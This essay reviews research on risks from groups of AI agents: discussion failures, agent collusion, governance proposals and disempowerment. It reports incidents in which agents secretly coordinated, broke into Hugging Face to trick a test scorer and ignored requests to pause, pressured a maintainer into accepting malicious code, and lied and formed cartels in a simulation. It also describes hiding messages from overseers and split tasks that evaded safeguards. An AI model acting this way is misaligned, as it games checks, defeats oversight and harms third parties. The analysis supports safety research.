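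Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this type about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, which is below chance, because the facts that every agent knew favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the errors came from the discussion. Human groups make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues also found that majorities gradually won over a moderator who had initially disagreed, and that agents dropped plans that met the required standards once a higher-status agent preferred something else.

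Making agents listen more to a lone dissenter would help here, but it could also make them easier to fool. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not warned about the liar but could catch it by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so an agent can listen to a lone dissenter without becoming easier to fool. But it needs to judge when to trust and when to doubt, and just training it to be more trusting or more sceptical will not teach it that.

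### Three security incidents

In August 2026 Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, examined three security incidents involving groups of agents. The largest happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a security test found a way to exchange messages, and many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In another, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated with one another. The third was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to other Claude agents.

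Anderson's first inference is that a group can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. The espionage campaign is the clearest example because no single piece of work looked dangerous enough for the safeguards to stop it, although people had deliberately divided the work that way. The OpenAI case is weaker support because, as Anderson acknowledges, agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Being in a group seems to have made this tendency worse. Some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it, and they used discoveries that others had shared.

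*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), published on the same day as Anderson's analysis, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the agents, then, thought the attack would help them with their own tasks and had not simply adopted a stranger's goal.

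OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They continued for days without improving their scores. This supports Anderson's second inference, that copies fail together, since most of the activity came from one unreleased research model. But the agents had also read the same public description of the test and passed the mistake on in messages, so it is unclear how much of the error came from their being copies and how much from the messages they exchanged.

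The incident is also the closest yet to a worrying example of group goals, which Hammond and colleagues did not have in 2025. Agents divided up the work, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. OpenAI found agents that had stopped considering their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Anderson expects rogue groups to develop more ambitious goals than their members, but concedes that this group kept to the modest aim of passing a test.

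The last inference is that training to prevent one failure can contribute to another. OpenAI believes that the secret communication grew out of training agents to work in teams, which is what one would do to prevent miscoordination. Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than OpenAI's, which comes from reviewing training records afterwards.

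The OpenAI incident was an extreme case, which limits what one can conclude from it. The company had turned off its usual monitoring for the test and was using models that refused fewer dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for the public ChatGPT. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In September 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the incident as the most severe of its kind that the company had identified.

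The investigation is also incomplete. According to METR's report of the same name, the independent team spent six days at OpenAI, and its agreement with the company excluded how well the safeguards had worked. The team examined almost nothing outside that one week, although agents had been using such message boards since May and the break-in at OpenAI itself continued after 13 July. Other outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

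### Does the problem shrink as models improve?

Hammond and colleagues expected better models to coordinate more easily, but thought that conflict and collusion might get worse. The results on pooling facts fit the prediction about coordination. Anthropic's tests, in which up to 80 agents built a computer game together, roughly fit it too, although all the games were bad. Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by each keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in that test, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

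The server test is more encouraging than the prediction, because the most capable model was also the best at making peace. But the Mythos models often locked the others out first, and did so effectively. Anthropic concludes that skill at a task and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities. Its tests cannot show which one improved the results, because successive models differ in training as well as ability.

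The results on collusion are less encouraging. In an earlier experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model tried to hide a message to another in ordinary text while a third, equally capable, acted as overseer and looked for it. GPT-2 never got a message past the overseer, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%, so the overseers did not improve as fast as the senders. Groups can also search more widely than separate agents. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for software flaws together, they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working alone, though the group used about four times as much computation. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

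Almost all the recent evidence comes from copies of one model, or at least from one developer's models, and it is hard to say whether that makes the risks look larger or smaller than they are. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. Variety should make it less likely that every agent floods the same queue at once, but it could also make misunderstandings more common, as it did between the two drivers trained on different rules. Of the cases here, only the petrol stations involved independent owners competing for real customers, and their software was far simpler than the agents in Anthropic's tests.

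## Would a world of many AI systems be good or bad for people, on this view?

Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build large numbers of advanced AI agents, though they say they do not necessarily advocate this. They expect it mainly because of competition. An agent that acts on its own and adapts has an advantage over a system that waits for a person, and the more firms use such agents, the more often the agents will interact. Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 paper, takes a similar view of technology in general in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a podcast interview from February 2025. He says a new technology only makes something possible, and military and economic competition pushes people to do it.

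People who expect a world of many AI agents may still disagree about whether it would be good. Hammond and colleagues think the most important possible gain is perhaps that benefits would be widely shared. They also mention helping people reach agreements, more robust and flexible systems, and new ways to make individual systems safe. They think tests, technical infrastructure and law could reduce the risks if people start work immediately.

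### Many powers or one?

In a multipolar world, many AI systems with different goals or principals hold power and none dominates. The Cooperative AI program has no common position on whether that would be better than a world with one dominant system. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out research on how to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. Such research is useful if several of these systems are going to exist, whether or not anyone would have chosen that. An online essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, treats a multipolar world as something people should aim for and Cooperative AI as a building block for it.

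In the interview, Dafoe, speaking for himself, argues that global coordination matters even more than alignment. If developers knew the limits within which their models behave as intended, a coordinated world could keep its use of AI within those limits, so imperfect alignment would not have to end badly. But even perfectly aligned models could lead to a devastating war if the great powers turned them on one another. Dafoe calls global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome, and says that a coordinated humanity could simply appoint a reasonable decision maker. He seems to think that agreement among the powers matters more than how many there are.

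Dafoe also describes a "win condition" in which responsible developers control the best models and use them to defend against misuse of weaker ones. Many people would have the weaker models because training costs fall quickly. He estimates that a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Dafoe does not say that one company or state must control the best models. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the plan always needs a "hegemon" with the newest model, so power would be far from equal.

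### What does "welfare" mean here?

The program aims to improve the joint welfare of those taking part, so whether a world of many AI systems would be good for people on this view depends on what welfare means. Hammond and colleagues, in discussing shared resources, define it as an overall measure of how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, and distinguish it from wellbeing. Welfare in this sense rises when an agent gets a compulsive gambler more credit on better terms, or when a misaligned agent achieves a goal nobody gave it. Dafoe and colleagues also write about using cooperation to improve "human welfare", which is closer to the everyday meaning.

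Under the narrower definition, a deal can be efficient for all the agents and still harm people who have no agent. Suppose firm B can either treat its waste, at a cost of 5, or pour it untreated into a river. Untreated waste would cost firm A 2 and some farmers downstream 6. A has the right to forbid it. The firms' agents agree that B may pollute if it pays A 3.5. B saves 5 and pays 3.5, while A receives 3.5 and loses 2, so each firm gains 1.5. The deal is on the Pareto frontier for the two firms, and neither agent has lied or broken a promise. But the farmers lose 6, which is twice the firms' combined gain of 3.

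The farmers would do better with an agent of their own. A can get at most 3 from any deal with B, so the farmers' agent could offer A slightly more than 3 to refuse, and the farmers would lose about 3 instead of 6. But if they can raise only 2, B can outbid them.

Hammond and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the gap between people who have AI agents and people who don't, or between people whose agents differ in strength or number. A stronger agent could persuade or exploit a weaker one in ways that regulators would find hard to catch. In early 2025, they thought access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other internet services. They worried that this would change because newer models give better answers when they spend more computing time on a question, so people can pay directly for better results.

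They suggest that governments subsidise access to AI and that developers build agents able to withstand stronger ones. A subsidy would get the farmers an agent, but not the 3 they need to pay A.

### One agent for many principals

The parties could also share an agent. If the two water firms did this, the agent would have no rival to guard against and could restrain both firms. The problem would then be how to weigh its principals' wishes, which Hammond and colleagues discuss under the name "pluralistic alignment".

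The standard way of training a model on many people's preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose five neighbours share an agent that uses this rule to choose between X, Y and Z. Three rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2. Y wins, although three of the five prefer X. If those three pretended to like Y least, X would still get 6 points, but Y would fall to 4 and Z would rise to 5, so X would win. The three therefore have a reason to lie to the agent about their preferences.

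Some researchers reject adding up preferences. Hammond and colleagues mention one alternative, an AI system that does not unjustifiably favour any party, including its user, its developer or a group in society. Dafoe proposes a more limited role for a shared system, as a mediator. Each side would tell the mediator its goals, resources and alternatives, and the mediator would only propose a solution. This could help where bargainers hold back information because they fear the other side will exploit it. But both sides still have to agree to use the mediator, and a firm that expects to win with its own agent has little reason to agree.

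### Safeguards and the failures they address

Testing agents together could reveal miscoordination, as happened with the two models trained on opposite driving rules, and perhaps collusion. But the agents that most need testing together often come from rival companies, which may not want to share them before release. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange the tests, for example through their AI safety institutes.

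Agent identities and reputation mainly address conflict. Repeated dealings can restrain the water firms, but not if an agent that has taken too much water can return the next day under a new name. A unique identifier would let others check its record. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, compare such identifiers to the tracking systems that show a ship's location, owner and past routes.

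An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats. Hammond and colleagues think this is less of a danger, because the agent would have to bear its own losses from carrying them out and escape punishment for doing so. However, identities may make collusion easier, since a cartel also needs to know which member cut its price.

Limits on commitments are meant to prevent threats that nobody can call off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. One safeguard is to keep a human in control, but some threats are credible only because no human can stop them, so those who want to make such threats will resist human control. Human control can also fail. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators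 had a minute to override it.

Circuit breakers, such as the trading halt in the 2010 flash crash, interrupt destabilising feedback but do not remove its cause. Hammond and colleagues also suggest tools for undoing agents' actions, which could keep a mistake from escalating.

Liability rules can protect people who have no agent. If B had to compensate the farmers, leaving its waste untreated would save it 5 but cost it 6, so it would treat the waste. But fault can be hard to prove. Courts often ask whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and the developer and the user may both have had no reason to expect what an agent did. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court also has to divide the responsibility. Under the existing doctrine of joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, but this helps only once the court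 knows who is responsible for each agent. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) is more doubtful. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret, and he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

### Who would put them in place?

In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *New Memo*, on governing systems of many agents, which drew on a workshop it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo lists five tasks: identify agents, evaluate them together, monitor them continuously, report incidents early and give companies incentives to behave responsibly. Much of this matches the 2025 proposals. The memo also calls for automated containment that works as fast as the agents, and for insurance and purchasing standards as well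 as liability. The foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), covered who should carry out each task.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts uses of AI agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as when a company processes claims with its own agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on rules, as in a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

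With each successive tier, the organisation using an agent can control less by itself and depends more on shared rules and public infrastructure. Although Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, they identify who could act on each risk, or describe the gap if nobody can. In their tiers, safeguards are easiest to apply where one organisation runs everything, but agents there also have the least reason to conflict.

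Other groups have made similar proposals. At an August 2026 workshop hosted by the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, 25 experts discussed agent infrastructure. AI Frontiers published the resulting proposals, which include public reports on how agents behave after release and limits on their access to the financial system, so that rogue agents cannot build up large sums. Official bodies have also begun to recognise the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three non-binding documents that treat interactions between agents as a risk: a US request for information, a Singaporean model framework and a Chinese research report.

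### Will capable agents cooperate anyway?

Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for the 80,000 Hours podcast, was not convinced at first that cooperation needed special research. He argued that an agent that can't cooperate is bad at its job, so companies already have a reason to teach cooperation, and that an agent at least as intelligent as a person should be able to work out how to avoid pointless conflict. Dafoe agrees that some skill in cooperation will come as a by-product of other work, but he argues that, as with a seatbelt, it is better to have the skill before the machines become powerful.

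He also doubts what he calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The hypothesis is that such systems will become so good at cooperating that they will solve the world's coordination problems for us.

Dafoe points out that people understand each other partly because they share a biology and much of their culture, while AI systems may have goals that no human has. For example, most people would refuse to stake a whole company on a coin toss, but an AI that valued every dollar equally would accept a 51% chance of doubling its money against a 49% chance of losing everything, and would keep accepting it each time it won. Its chance of having any money left after ten such bets would be about 1 in 1,000. Letting others inspect an AI's workings may not make it easier to trust, because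 its developer could hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that reverses its behaviour.

These arguments give reasons for doubt but are not evidence, and Wiblin gave some arguments on the other side. For example, one can copy software and test how it responds to an offer, which is impossible with a person. Dafoe's point about timing is also incomplete. He admits that if safety researchers had not developed a useful technique, the market might have produced it about two years later, and the same could be true of cooperation. Early work is therefore most valuable on skills that companies will not pay for in time, which probably include restraint that mainly benefits people other than the customer.

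### Could AI systems cooperate against people?

Misaligned systems would be more dangerous if they worked well together, a problem Hammond and colleagues raise themselves. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to check another, and these plans fail if the two collude. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting how systems communicate and by giving them different designs, training data and goals. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few people have tested how well the plans resist collusion. Anthropic's simulated sellers matched one another's prices even after losing every direct way to communicate, which suggests that restricting communication will not always be enough.

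In a broader reply, Dafoe says he still thinks the 2020 paper's hypothesis is probably true and that broad gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. He compares cooperation to trade, which can hurt people whose partners switch to someone else. He thinks nearly everyone benefits from trade in the end because they can look for another role.

This reply is incomplete because it assumes that those left out have something to offer. Wiblin gave the example of factory farming, where better cooperation among humans has meant more suffering for animals, which cannot bargain. Dafoe accepted that this might be "a cautionary tale for humans". He said that if AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with people, people may be left behind as trading partners and decision makers.

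### Would one dominant system be safer?

A single dominant system would have no rival to fight. Dafoe describes a version of this idea that he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Rival AI systems would jointly build a third one, each would check it for secret bias, and they would then let it make the decisions. This is fairer than letting one country or company win a race. But each side would need to rule out hidden backdoors, which Dafoe thinks could be very hard to find. The rivals would also have to cooperate to build the system, before it could make them cooperate.

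*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligent systems to expect, argues that a world with several tends to be safer. This depends on whether good systems can contain bad ones. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. With one system, the chance of disaster is 10%. With ten, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 65%, but the chance that half or more are is only about one in 600. Ten systems are therefore much safer if a majority of good ones can contain the bad ones, but a single system is safer if one bad system can do irreparable harm.

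Dafoe thinks the balance between attack and defence needs more study. He suspects that biological weapons strongly favour the attacker, because much of the damage would happen before a vaccine was widely available. Having ten systems also stops being an advantage if they all run on the same model and fail together.

The calculation leaves out the people who control the systems. A dominant system perfectly aligned with its principal would give that principal power nobody else could check. Having many systems avoids this only if they serve different people and are roughly equal in strength, which agentic inequality makes doubtful. The program's texts do not settle which danger is greater.

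### Could people lose influence without any conflict?

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked who delegates decisions to AI systems and what those parties are responsible for. When many parties delegate to many systems, there may be nobody responsible for the combined result, even if each party can answer for its own agent. Hammond and colleagues share this concern, but deliberately chose smaller and more concrete examples than the catastrophes that Critch and Krueger imagined.

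The two approaches also lead to different remedies. Research on agents' incentives leads to better contracts, reputations and penalties, while research on delegation also covers whether people should delegate at all. Hammond and colleagues come close to raising that question when they say that not deploying agents may at least avoid making things worse if principals are deeply opposed to each other.

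Jan Kulveit, who led the part of the 2025 report on emergent agency, and other colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may lose influence even if AI systems cooperate smoothly. Suppose the two water firms' agents always keep their agreements. Each year, each firm earns a little more by leaving one more decision to its agent. After twenty years, the managers dislike where the firm is going, but none of them understands the business well enough to run it, and a firm that went back to human decisions would lose customers to its rival. Each step made both firms better off, so there was never a conflict in the sense that Hammond and colleagues use, and joint tests and circuit breakers would not have detected a problem.

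The program has only partial replies. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could make people's interests easier to represent by letting far more people take part in collective decisions. Dafoe describes a Google DeepMind study in which a language model drafted statements of common ground for people who disagreed about policy, and did so better than the humans employed for the same task. Such tools may help people work out together what they want, but they do not give a firm or government a reason to listen to people whose work or judgment it no longer needs.
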